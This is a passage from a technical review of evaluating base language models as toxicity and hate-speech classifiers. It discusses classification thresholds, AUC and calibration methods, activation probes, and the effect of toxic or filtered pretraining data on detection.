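Some of the errors come from the ranking, so a different threshold wouldn't fix them. On average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Political hate speech, which academic datasets rarely focus on, was overrepresented among the hateful tweets that the best models missed. Average precision was higher for languages and countries whose academic datasets had similar targets of hate to their tweets, with a correlation of 0.76.

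For the best model in each language or country, no threshold gave both precision and recall above 50%. The highest F1 was 47%, for India. But when hate speech is rare, scores can give a low F1 and still rank tweets usefully, as they did here. If moderators reviewed the 10% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find 70% to 90% of the hateful ones in most samples, though only 40% in Turkish. Reviewing a random 10% would find about 10%.

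### The threshold in the reference labels

A second threshold, often 0.5, converts human ratings or Perspective scores into the yes-or-no labels against which the model's judgments are compared. Moving this threshold relabels borderline texts, so a judgment that was counted as right can be counted as wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

Badhe and colleagues describe three comments that the model gave the same toxicity score, 0.910. Their average human ratings were 0.70, 0.60 and 0.52. With a cutoff of 0.5 on the human ratings, all three are labeled toxic and the model is right about all of them. With a cutoff of 0.55 it is right about two, and with 0.65 about one.

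Researchers have used different cutoffs for ToxiGen. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and annotators rated a sample from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very offensive). To measure annotator agreement, the paper treated ratings below 3 as non-toxic, 3 as ambiguous and above 3 as toxic. All three annotators chose the same class in only 55% of cases, although at least two agreed in 93%.

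*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) used ToxiGen to test small base models and counted a text as toxic if its rating was above 2.5. One of the published examples tells someone to stop trying to control a discussion about the Black community. Its average rating is 2.7, and the annotators were unsure whether the writer meant harm. The text is toxic under the 2.5 cutoff but would be non-toxic if the boundaries of Hartvigsen and colleagues were applied to the average. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether a base model's "No" is scored as an error.

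The cutoff that turns human ratings into toxic or non-toxic labels can also change the AUC, unlike the threshold for the model's scores. Suppose the model's scores and the human ratings are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. If half of the texts are labeled toxic, the AUC is about 0.73. If only the top tenth are labeled toxic, the model's ranking stays the same but the AUC rises to about 0.77, because the toxic class no longer includes the mildest cases.

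A Perspective score of 0.5 is an especially awkward threshold. Because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a half-toxic set, a score of 0.5 would at best mean that a comment in that set had an even chance of being toxic. In a collection that is 5% toxic but otherwise similar, the chance would be only 5%. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters, so the label for a longer comment could fail to reflect an insult at the end that was in the base model's input.

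### Confidence that doesn't follow difficulty

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't Go To Extremes* that a threshold based on the scores themselves, such as trusting only verdicts with a confidence above 0.8, would not carry over between models or datasets. They tested two tuned models, LLaMA-2-7b-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as well as Mixtral-8x7b, but did not specify whether they used its base or tuned version. The task was to detect implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility without openly hateful words.

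The study used three balanced test sets: 1,200 posts each from Latent Hatred and SBIC, and 260 statements from ToxiGen. Every prompt contained six demonstrations. The study measured confidence in three ways: asking the model for a percentage, checking how often its answers agreed across several runs, and taking the probability of the answer word.

With each method, confidence stayed in much the same range whether the dataset was easy or hard. The probabilities from LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 were mostly above 0.9, while Mixtral's were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. LLaMA-2's confidence hardly differed between Latent Hatred, where its F1 was between 0.63 and 0.72 depending on the prompt, and ToxiGen, where its F1 was around 0.9. A rule that accepts verdicts above 0.8 would keep nearly all of LLaMA-2's and discard most of Mixtral's, including many correct ones on the easy dataset.

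A narrow range of scores near the 0.5 threshold also makes a model's verdicts unstable, because a small change in the answer prior can flip a large share of them. Mixtral's results are consistent with this. When the prompt offered "A: Yes" and "B: No", the model flagged every post in SBIC, which gives an F1 of 0.667, but only 16% of the toxic statements in ToxiGen.

The SBIC result also shows that a poor threshold can hide how well a model's scores separate hateful posts from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.836 for this prompt, which measures whether correct answers have higher confidence than incorrect ones. Mixtral answered "Yes" to every post, so it was correct on exactly the hateful posts, and in this case the figure equals the ordinary AUC for separating hateful posts from harmless ones. If the scores for each group follow a normal distribution with equal spread,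 a better threshold would have given about 75% accuracy instead of 50%.

Changing the threshold would not remove all of the false positives. The researchers attribute many of them to mentions of sensitive groups or topics in harmless posts, such as a headline about vandals targeting a Black woman's home. If the mention itself raises the score, no single threshold can correct these errors.

### What to report

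A single accuracy or F1 score describes a model's performance at only one threshold. A study of base models should report the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, or on the prevalence of toxicity if the texts within each class stay the same. It should also show the full curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, since two models with the same AUC can differ greatly at the strict thresholds that rare toxicity requires.

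McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure than AUC when one class is rare. They show that the precision-recall area can unduly favour improvements for subpopulations in which positive labels are more common. In toxicity detection, this could mean favouring better rankings of comments about the groups that attract the most abuse. The precision-recall curve is still useful for describing how a method would work at a particular prevalence, as long as the study states that prevalence.

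For any threshold it uses, a study should give the share of toxic texts flagged, t, and the share of harmless texts flagged, f. Readers can then estimate the precision for another prevalence b:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,b}{t\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

This assumes that the toxic and harmless texts are of the same kinds as before, which is often untrue when a method moves from a test set to a real platform. A random sample avoids that assumption but needs a lot of labelling. For Kenya, Tonneau and colleagues' annotators read 20,000 tweets to find 31 hateful ones. If a method caught 80% of those 31, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points.

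How a threshold was chosen matters as much as its value. Hartmann and colleagues describe the thresholds researchers have used with Perspective as arbitrary and often unreported. Researchers should report whether they used a default of 0.5 or fitted the threshold. If they fitted it, they should also report how many labelled texts they used, what share were toxic, and whether any were also in the test set. If the reference labels come from applying a cutoff to a scale, researchers should repeat the evaluation with a slightly higher and a slightly lower cutoff.

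The best F1 over all thresholds is also informative when it is low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 against human labels for political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. Perspective was built to detect something other than political incivility, and changing the threshold could not make up for that.

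## Tests of calibration methods

Calibration methods are meant to find a good threshold without a labelled development set. They differ mainly in the texts they use to estimate the answer prior.

### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration, the method of Zhao and colleagues, divides each label's probability by the probability that label gets when a content-free input replaces the text, as in the earlier example with a neutral text. It then picks the label with the larger result. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. The method assumes that a content-free input should get 50%, so it treats the other 11.8 points as bias.

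With two labels, this only moves the threshold. If p is a comment's toxicity score and c is the score of the content-free input, the comment counts as toxic when

$$\frac{p}{c} > \frac{1-p}{1-c}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > c$$

In the example, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.618. The AUC doesn't change, for the same reason as with domain-conditional PMI. Zhao and colleagues also considered subtracting the content-free input's probabilities instead of dividing by them, but with two labels this gives the same verdicts.

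"Calibrate Before Use" reports a largest accuracy improvement of 30.0 points, which matches the result for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on news topics without demonstrations (43.9% to 73.9%). However, the paper's results include a larger improvement, from 22.0% to 59.7% on a task with 14 topics. The two-class results are more relevant to toxicity, and they are mixed. On film reviews with eight demonstrations, calibration raised the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy from 54.0% to 82.0%, while the largest model's accuracy went from 95.6% to 95.3%. On the other two-class task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, calibration never changed the largest model's accuracy by more than two points.

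Accuracy also depends on the choice of content-free input. On film reviews with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." For their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from "N/A", the empty string and a marker for a masked word. This combination scored 79.0%, but a researcher without labels couldn't have known that it would do better than "N/A" alone.

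### Why "N/A" may not be neutral

Contextual calibration assumes that a model should be undecided about a content-free input such as "N/A", which is doubtful for toxicity. "N/A" contains no rude language, so a model that understands the question should answer "No" with some confidence. If it gives "N/A" a toxicity score of 0.10, the method treats this correct answer as bias and lowers the threshold to 0.10. A model that understands the question better may therefore flag more harmless comments after calibration.

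*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar failure on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When both the question and the sentence are "N/A", they match, so the model tends to predict that the sentence contains the answer. Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%. The paper doesn't specify whether this was a base or a tuned version.

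Even in sentiment classification, "N/A" isn't neutral for every model. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that calibrating GPT-J, a base model with six billion parameters, with "N/A" made it favour positive answers. This implies that the model treated "N/A" as slightly negative. A longer string of "N/A"s made the problem worse, but the same number of random English words didn't cause it.

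These failures occur across a wide range of tasks. On the 279 tasks in *Beyond Performance*, contextual calibration gave Llama 2 little or no improvement. It considerably increased label bias in the tuned versions and sometimes increased it in the base versions too.

### Random words from the same dataset

In domain-context calibration, Fei and colleagues replaced "N/A" with random words from the texts to be classified. The method draws words from the pooled unlabelled texts, as many as an average text contains, and puts them into the prompt. It repeats this 20 times, averages the label probabilities and divides by the averages as before. With a fixed prompt and two labels, the average score of the random-word texts becomes the threshold, so the AUC again stays the same.

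The idea came from a test on TweetEval-hate, a set of tweets with nearly equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples. GPT-J gave "hate" and "neutral" about equal probability when prompted with random English words, but gave "hate" 95% when the random words came from the tweets. If those words from the tweets were used as the calibration prompt, a tweet would need a "hate" probability above 0.95 to count as hateful.

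Fei and colleagues attribute this to word associations. Medical notes contain words associated with illness even when the patient is healthy, so a model may lean towards "sick" for almost any note. Similarly, tweets in a hate-speech dataset tend to mention the groups that hate speech targets, even when the tweets aren't hateful. Fei and colleagues add that dataset creators may deliberately include harmless texts that look hateful.

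Mixing the words may add to the effect. Suppose half of the tweets contain three abusive words out of 20 and the other half contain none. Then 7.5% of all the words are abusive, and a random draw of 20 contains at least one of them 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the real tweets. A high score for "hate" would then partly be a reasonable reading of the jumble rather than a bias.

Whatever the cause, the method worked well on hateful and offensive language. The table shows macro-F1 (in percent) for the two base models with eight demonstrations.

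| Dataset | GPT-J: none | GPT-J: contextual | GPT-J: domain-context | GPT-3: none | GPT-3: contextual | GPT-3: domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetEval-hate | 32.8 | 36.4 | 61.2 | 36.8 | 49.5 | 59.0 |
| TweetEval-offensive | 59.4 | 51.0 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 64.8 |
| White supremacist forum | 51.5 | 41.6 | 57.3 | 49.9 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| ETHOS, any hate | 48.4 | 60.1 | 70.2 | – | – | – |
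| ETHOS, religion | 30.7 | 28.0 | 43.8 | – | – | – |
| ETHOS, national origin | 23.1 | 18.2 | 40.7 | – | – | – |
| ETHOS, race | 36.4 | 44.8 | 51.4 | 40.0 | 33.2 | 47.0 |

Domain-context calibration raised the score in all 11 cases, while contextual calibration lowered it in six. On ETHOS as a whole, domain-context calibration also cut the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations from 16.1 points to 2.5.

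Contextual calibration did worst without demonstrations. On three sets of tweets about hate, offensive language and irony, it lowered GPT-J's average from 56.0 to 30.9 and GPT-3's from 51.5 to 36.2. Random guessing would score close to 50, so the calibrated answers were probably very one-sided. This would happen if the models classified "N/A" as harmless, but the paper doesn't report the scores for "N/A" on these tasks.

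Correction raises GPT-J's macro-F1 on TweetEval-hate from 32.8 to 61.2, which is a large improvement but still a modest result. A model that always answered "hate" on a balanced set would get about the same score as the uncorrected model. The corrected score suggests an accuracy a little above 60%. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread and the new threshold is near the best one, the AUC is about 0.66. The model could rank the tweets this well before the correction, but its answer prior kept almost all of that ability from showing in its answers.

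The answer prior can also exaggerate the benefit of instruction tuning. When the prompt described the task, base GPT-3 averaged 47.7 on the three sets of tweets, compared with 64.1 for text-davinci-002, its instruction-tuned relative. Domain-context calibration raised the averages to 68.6 and 68.1. The tuned model kept a ten-point lead when the prompt contained only demonstrations, so tuning sometimes improved more than the choice of threshold.

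Calibration also changed which label words worked best. Without calibration, GPT-J did better on TweetEval-hate with "X" and "Y", or with "favor" and "against", than with "neutral" and "hate". After domain-context calibration, "neutral" and "hate" were the best pair. Comparing label words at a threshold of 0.5 can therefore lead a researcher to discard the most informative ones.

### Limits of domain-context calibration

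A jumble of words is still not a neutral comment, because most jumbles resemble harmless comments when toxic ones are rare. If only 5% of comments are toxic and each contains three abusive words out of 20, just 14% of 20-word jumbles contain an abusive word. If most jumbles also score like typical harmless comments, the threshold falls in the middle of the harmless class, and about half of the harmless comments score above it.

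The results on the forum dataset in the table are some evidence that the method can work when the classes are moderately imbalanced. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (Cho et al., 2024) reports that about 87% of the dataset's posts are in the largest class and 11% in the next. If Fei and colleagues' two-class version keeps that ratio, always giving the more common answer would score a macro-F1 of about 47. GPT-J scores higher, at 57.3, and GPT-3 slightly higher, at 52.0.

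The method doesn't always help on balanced data either. Cho and colleagues tested GPT2-XL on TweetEval-hate without demonstrations. Its macro-F1 was 37.56 both before and after domain-context calibration, which is what a constant answer would score if about 60% of the tweets were in one class. Contextual calibration raised the score to 42.97, still below what random guessing would score. Moving the threshold therefore made the answers less one-sided but didn't show that GPT2-XL could recognise hateful tweets.

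Fei and colleagues found that GPT-J classified long texts better when calibrated with long strings of random words, and short texts better with short strings. This suggests that the answer prior changes with length. Calibrating each comment with random strings of the same length could therefore change how the comments rank, which calibrating with a single average for the whole dataset cannot do.

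### Averages over real comments

Batch calibration, the method of Zhou and colleagues, averages the label probabilities over a batch of unlabelled test texts instead of artificial inputs, then divides each text's probabilities by those averages. In a two-label task, this means a comment counts as toxic if its score is above the batch average.

Zhou and colleagues tested batch calibration on 13 language tasks, none about toxicity, with one demonstration per class. Average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L. Contextual calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's average to 62.4%. Batch calibration worked well with only about ten unlabelled texts. However, it lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy by about three points on each of two tests of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

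"Batch Calibration: Rethinking Calibration for In-Context Learning and Prompt Engineering" describes contextual calibration as rotating the boundary between the two answers, and domain-context and batch calibration as shifting it. When the two probabilities add up to one, all possible scores lie on a single line, and a rotated or shifted boundary cuts that line at one point, so the difference in geometry doesn't give any of these methods a better ranking.

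A second version of batch calibration multiplies the correction by a strength γ. Unlike the first version, it needs labelled examples, which the researchers use to choose γ. It raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy by one more point. With two labels and a fixed prompt, changing γ only moves the threshold again, so choosing γ means fitting a threshold to the labelled examples.

Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, developed a closely related correction for word priors called prior-matching. It weights each label so that the average probability of each class over unlabelled texts equals an assumed share, which by default is the same for every class. They also tested a simpler version that divides each label's probability by its probability for an empty string, which is contextual calibration with a different input.

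The tests used instruction-tuned models, mainly FlanT5-large, with six prompt templates per task and 25 pairs of label words for the two-class tasks. The table shows average accuracy.

| Task | No correction | Empty string | Prior-matching | Best threshold, using labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, IMDB | 85.4% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 93.5% |
| Film reviews, Rotten Tomatoes | 78.8% | 89.1% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
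| Product reviews, Amazon | 86.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| Question pairs with the same meaning | 65.4% | 77.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% |

On reviews, prior-matching came within half a point of the best possible threshold without using any labels. On Rotten Tomatoes, the standard deviation across prompts and label words fell from 14.0 points to 1.6, so most of the sensitivity to wording on this task came from where the threshold was set. But the researchers point out that FlanT5 was trained on similar tasks, and none of the test tasks was about toxicity. A base model may therefore rank texts less consistently when judging toxicity, which would limit what calibration can recover.

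### When toxic comments are rare

By default, prior-matching assumes that toxic and harmless comments are equally common. Batch calibration doesn't make this assumption explicitly, but its effect is similar because many scores normally fall on each side of the average.

Suppose a batch contains one toxic comment with a score of 0.77 and nine harmless ones with scores of 0.40, 0.35, 0.31, 0.27, 0.25, 0.21, 0.18, 0.15 and 0.13. The usual threshold of 0.5 classifies all ten correctly. The next table shows what several corrections would do, assuming the model gives "N/A" a score of 0.10.

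| Correction | Threshold | Comments flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1 | 100% |
| Contextual, with "N/A" | 0.10 | 10 | 10% |
| Batch | 0.30 | 4 | 70% |
| Prior-matching, equal shares | 0.28 | 4 | 70% |
| Prior-matching, 10% toxic | 0.83 | 0 | 90% |

The AUC is 1 in every row. Batch calibration lowers the accuracy because three harmless comments score just above 0.302, the average of the ten scores.

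The last row is more surprising, because prior-matching fails even with the correct share of toxic comments. It makes the average probability equal 10%, which is different from flagging 10% of the comments. The nine harmless comments all score above zero and together account for much of the total that this average allows, so the method has to lower every score so much that the toxic comment falls below 0.5. Ranking the comments and flagging the top 10% would have worked, but only if the researcher knew the share of toxic comments.

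Calibration would still be useful if the prompt strongly favoured "Yes". For example, adding 2 to each comment's log-odds would put all ten probabilities of "Yes" above 0.5, for an accuracy of 10%. Batch calibration would raise this to 60%, which is still below the 90% accuracy of always answering "No".

Cho and colleagues tested calibration on real data, using the four-class version of the forum dataset. They gave four demonstrations to GPT2-XL, OPT-2.7B and four Llama models, none of them listed as a chat version. Batch calibration lowered macro-F1 for all six models, with the largest drop, from 23.96 to 18.25, for Llama 3 8B. Contextual and domain-context calibration each lowered the score for five of the six.

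Before correction, four of the six models scored exactly 23.96 and the other two were within 0.04 of it, so all six were probably giving nearly every post the most common label. Batch calibration made their answers more varied, but that doesn't help if the new answers are wrong. Random answers spread evenly over the four classes would score about 15. The corrected scores show that balancing a classifier's answers can make it worse, but not that the models lost any knowledge.

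### Prototypical calibration

Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, try to identify the classes from the model's scores instead of assuming their sizes. They collect the log-probabilities that the model gives each label for a set of unlabelled texts, then fit a mixture of normal distributions, one for each class. An algorithm matches each cluster to the label that its scores most strongly indicate. A new text gets the label of the cluster in which its scores are most likely.

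The method fits a normal mixture 100 times from different starting points and keeps the fit whose clusters match the labels best. The mixture also estimates the size of each cluster, but the method ignores these sizes when classifying new texts, because class proportions may differ in the test set. This makes it less dependent on the classes being equally common. In the paper's tests, an unbalanced set of unlabelled texts still reduced accuracy somewhat.

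Han and colleagues tested prototypical calibration with the base models GPT-2, GPT-neo, GPT-J and Bloom on nine tasks, none of which involved toxicity. On average, accuracy was 13 points higher than without calibration and 6 points higher than with contextual calibration. For GPT2-XL on film reviews with four demonstrations, accuracy was 66.3% without calibration, 79.9% with contextual calibration and 90.4% with prototypical calibration. Prototypical calibration didn't help GPT2-XL decide whether one sentence follows from another, which the researchers attribute to scores that barely distinguished the classes.

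This method can do more than move the threshold. If both clusters have the same spread, the boundary is a single point halfway between their means. If the spreads differ, there can be two boundaries. Suppose the log-odds have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for harmless comments, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 for toxic ones. Comments with log-odds between about −2.15 and −0.12 then count as harmless, and all others count as toxic, including those with the lowest log-odds. A new score based on the two clusters would change the ranking and the AUC, but in this case it would also treat those lowest comments as toxic.

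Toxicity scores may also overlap too much for the method to find the right clusters. Two normal distributions of equal size and spread form two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92. On CivilComments, Gopher's mean scores for toxic and non-toxic comments are only about one standard deviation apart, so the scores would form a single peak, and a mixture model could easily split them by something other than toxicity, such as length or topic.

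Zhou and colleagues found the method unstable on their tasks. On questions about short passages, it lowered PaLM 2-L's average accuracy from 90.0% to 64.4%, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points across five sets of demonstrations. The method may have matched clusters to the wrong labels in some runs. It also needed more than 500 unlabelled texts before its accuracy settled, although Han and colleagues got acceptable results on three two-class tasks with only a few.

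### Calibrating on the demonstrations

A researcher who puts demonstrations in the prompt already has some labelled texts, and *Beyond Performance* proposes using them for calibration. Its method, leave-one-out calibration, removes one demonstration from the prompt, asks the model to classify that text using the others, and repeats this for each demonstration. Without the removal, the model could copy the answer from the prompt.

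The method averages the resulting probabilities within each class and then across classes. An unequal mix of demonstrations therefore doesn't distort the estimate, and the share of toxic comments in the test set doesn't affect it. With two labels, the new threshold is halfway between the average scores of the toxic and harmless demonstrations. If the demonstrations had the same average scores as the comments in the invented batch, the threshold would be 0.51, and all ten verdicts would be correct.

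With 8 or 16 demonstrations, this method clearly outperformed contextual and domain-context calibration across the 279 tasks, for both base and tuned models. It fits a threshold but needs only the labels already in the prompt. The main risk is that such a small set of demonstrations may not be typical. If the researcher picked especially clear cases of toxicity, the threshold could be too high for milder ones.

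### When each comment has its own demonstrations

Calibration can change the AUC if a program picks demonstrations similar to each comment, because each prompt then has its own answer prior. Subtracting a separate estimate of the prior for each comment can improve the ranking if the estimates are good, but can worsen it otherwise.

*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) estimates these priors from the surprise of each demonstration's label. The surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label just before it appears in the prompt. A "Yes" with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, while one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30.

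On four two-class tasks, a more surprising label usually shifted the prior further towards that label. The models also tended to avoid the most recent label, the opposite of the recency bias in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. A fixed correction for recency would therefore help some models and harm others.

In surprise calibration, Tan and colleagues train a small neural network on labelled examples to turn the sequence of surprises into an adjustment for each label. With a fixed prompt, the surprises and the adjustment are the same for every comment, so the method only moves the threshold. It can change the AUC if the demonstrations differ by comment.

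They tested it on Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters, which they describe as pretrained. Each prompt contained three demonstrations that shared words with the text. None of the eight datasets was about toxicity, and the closest was about spam in YouTube comments.

| Method | 3B, average of eight tasks | 7B, average of eight tasks | 3B, spam | 7B, spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 74.1% | 77.4% | 86.5% | 87.5% |
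| Contextual, separately for each text | 72.8% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 84.2% |
| Batch, once for the dataset | 76.5% | 78.8% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Batch, separately for each text | 76.0% | 78.8% | 77.0% | 80.9% |
| Surprise | 78.7% | 81.0% | 90.6% | 90.6% |

On spam, both methods that estimated a prior for each text without training did worse than no calibration. Adjusting to each prompt is therefore not enough if the estimate is poor. The results for contextual calibration suggest that its problems with "N/A" persist in newer models.

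Surprise calibration did best on average for both models, but it had the advantage of learning from labels. Its network could also learn more than the answer prior, because the surprises reveal the demonstrations' labels, and a text often has the same label as the demonstrations that resemble it. The network could raise the score for spam whenever similar demonstrations were spam, much like the word-matching rule that Prabhumoye and colleagues tested on insults. Part of the gain in accuracy would then come from the labelled examples instead of the language model. Tan and colleagues don't test for this, but it would matter in a study of how well a base model can identify toxicity.

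*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) presents a trained method for statistical calibration. Its calibrator, trained on three models and ten tasks, predicts a confidence score from a model's answers to the demonstrations. It worked on new tasks and on four models it hadn't seen in training, and it cut the calibration error of Google's Gemini by more than half. The score could help a moderator decide which verdicts to trust, but it doesn't necessarily correct the verdicts of a base model that answers "Yes" to almost everything.

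## Evidence from internal representations and training data

Calibration moves the threshold, but the scores still come from one question and one pair of label words. Two other kinds of evidence depend less on the prompt. Researchers can look for a representation of toxicity in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. They can also change how much toxic text goes into training and measure the effect.

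### A toxicity probe for GPT-2

At each layer, a model represents a text as a list of activations, h. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads this list:

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The researcher runs labelled comments through the model, records h for each one, and fits the weights w and the constant b to the labels without changing the model. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a comment scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction. Like generative scoring, a probe needs no label words. Fitting b also sets the threshold, which gives a probe an advantage over a prompt scored with a threshold of 0.5.

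Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a probe on the last layer's activations in the base model GPT2-medium, averaged over all the tokens in a comment. They used 561,808 labelled comments from Jigsaw and set aside a tenth for validation, on which the probe was 94% accurate.

The 48.9% that He and colleagues got by asking the same model a question isn't comparable to the probe's result, because their test sets were balanced. If the Jigsaw comments are mostly harmless, always answering "not toxic" could be almost as accurate as the probe.

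Lee and colleagues also found the words in the model's vocabulary closest to the probe's direction. Nearly all of them were vulgar, so the probe may mainly detect swear words. However, some of the network's weights that point in a similar direction promote words such as "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "coward". GPT-2's representation of toxicity therefore seems to include insults without profanity.

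The direction also affects what the model writes. On 1,199 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text, subtracting the probe's vector from the last layer lowered the average Perspective score of the continuations from 0.453 to 0.245. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. This is evidence that GPT-2 uses the direction when it writes, but the experiment didn't test whether the model also uses it when asked to judge a comment's toxicity.

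### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li and colleagues, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether a model represents toxicity more clearly after seeing more toxic text. They started with tiny networks that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions, so that the directions for different features had to overlap. They measured the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

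$$E_i = \max_{j\neq i} |v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length one. A value of 0 means no overlap. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high, and it dropped sharply as the researchers added more examples. By analogy, a language model trained on clean text might represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts.

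For the main experiment, the researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, a base model with about one billion parameters, from scratch. They trained every version on the same amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They then varied the proportion of added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The total training data ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

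They then asked the models yes-or-no questions about ToxiGen statements, with four demonstrations in the prompt. Detection improved consistently as the share of 4chan data rose. The paper plots these scores without listing the values.

This dose-response relationship is good evidence that training matters. The question, the demonstrations and the clean data were the same for every version, so the prompt alone can't explain why the scores rose with exposure to toxic text. A general improvement in the model is also unlikely, because MMLU accuracy stayed between 31.2% and 32.8% with the total number of training tokens held equal.

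But the scores may also have risen because of the answer prior, if 4chan posts made OLMo more inclined to say "Yes" and the clean model said it too rarely. This is a real concern because the models' accuracy on BoolQ was between 50% and 58%, below the 62.2% for always giving the more common answer. Li and colleagues report no AUCs that would rule out this explanation.

### A difference of about one point

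Their probes avoid this problem. OLMo-1B has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens. The researchers trained a separate probe on each head's activations at the last token of a statement, for a total of 384 probes. They used 8,960 human-labeled ToxiGen statements, four-fifths for training and the rest for validation.

The average probe was more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan than in the one trained only on C4 (p = 0.0002), with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18. The paper doesn't state the unit, but it must be percentage points, because two accuracies written as fractions can't differ by more than 1.

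The midpoint of the interval is 0.93 points, or about 17 of the 1,792 validation statements. For a single probe with 70% accuracy, sampling error alone would be about 1.1 points. Averaging over hundreds of heads makes a small difference easier to detect, but the heads belong to the same network and aren't independent experiments. The comparison is strong evidence that these two networks differ, but weaker evidence that another pair of training runs would differ by the same amount.

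The p-value and the interval probably come from different tests, because an interval so narrow and so far from zero would normally go with a p-value well below 0.0002.

Even a large amount of 4chan data hardly changed the average probe's accuracy, so whatever most of these probes detect was already present in a model trained on clean text. C4 may contain enough arguments, news and discussion of abuse to teach the concept of toxicity. Or the probes may mostly learn from their labels which ordinary words are common in toxic statements, which would not require the model to have that concept. Training probes on an untrained copy of OLMo-1B would help show how much of the accuracy comes from the labels.

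Li and colleagues emphasize the best heads, because the model trained with 4chan had more heads with high probe accuracy. They also trained probes on Jigsaw comments and listed the 50 words or word fragments closest to the toxicity direction in each model. They counted about 6 toxic words for the clean model and 11 for the model trained with 4chan. Most of the remaining entries are fragments with no obvious connection to toxicity. Some are names of groups, including "Gay" for the clean model and "Jews" for the 4chan model, so the direction may partly reflect who a comment is about.

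The best heads made a much larger difference when the researchers used them to change the models' writing. While the model continued ToxiGen prompts, they shifted the activations of 30 selected heads away from toxicity. The next table gives Perspective scores from 0 to 100, followed by the model's prediction loss on ordinary text, where lower is better.

| Intervention | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan |
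|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 (2.60) | 49.50 (2.62) |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 (2.62) | 29.07 (2.62) |
| Weak shift | 36.30 (2.63) | 16.25 (2.65) |
| Medium shift | 28.31 (2.72) | 8.19 (2.85) |
| Strong shift | 19.82 (2.88) | 2.63 (3.23) |

Without an intervention, the model trained on 4chan wrote more toxic text than the clean model, but with even a weak intervention it wrote far less, at almost the same loss. This suggests that toxic training data gave the model a more usable direction, though the researchers chose the 10% version because it did best in this test. The benefit shrank above 10%.

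The row for the prompt is the most relevant to prompted judgments. The same prompt lowered toxicity by 20 points in the model trained on 4chan and by 9 in the clean model. The 4chan model started out more toxic, but it also ended up slightly less toxic than the clean one. It could apparently use the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text when prompted, at least when writing.

### Filtering toxic text out

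Two years earlier, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, had studied the effect of removing toxic text. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter base models on versions of C4 that excluded documents above a certain Perspective score. The strictest filter removed everything above 0.3 and left 61% of the data. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8%.

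Removing more toxic text from the training data made the models worse at identifying toxicity. The inverse filter, which removed the least toxic text, gave the best results on every toxicity dataset, even though it left less training data than using no filter. Having less text therefore can't be the only reason the other filtered models got worse.

However, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model on labelled examples before testing it. Their results measure how well a model can learn to classify toxicity after different kinds of pretraining, not how well the base model answers a question about it. They suspect that prompted results would correlate strongly with theirs, but say they can't establish this.

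In another experiment, they removed one source at a time from the Pile, a large mixture of training texts. The table shows some of the scores for identifying toxicity. DynaHate contains adversarial examples of hate speech, collected in several rounds.

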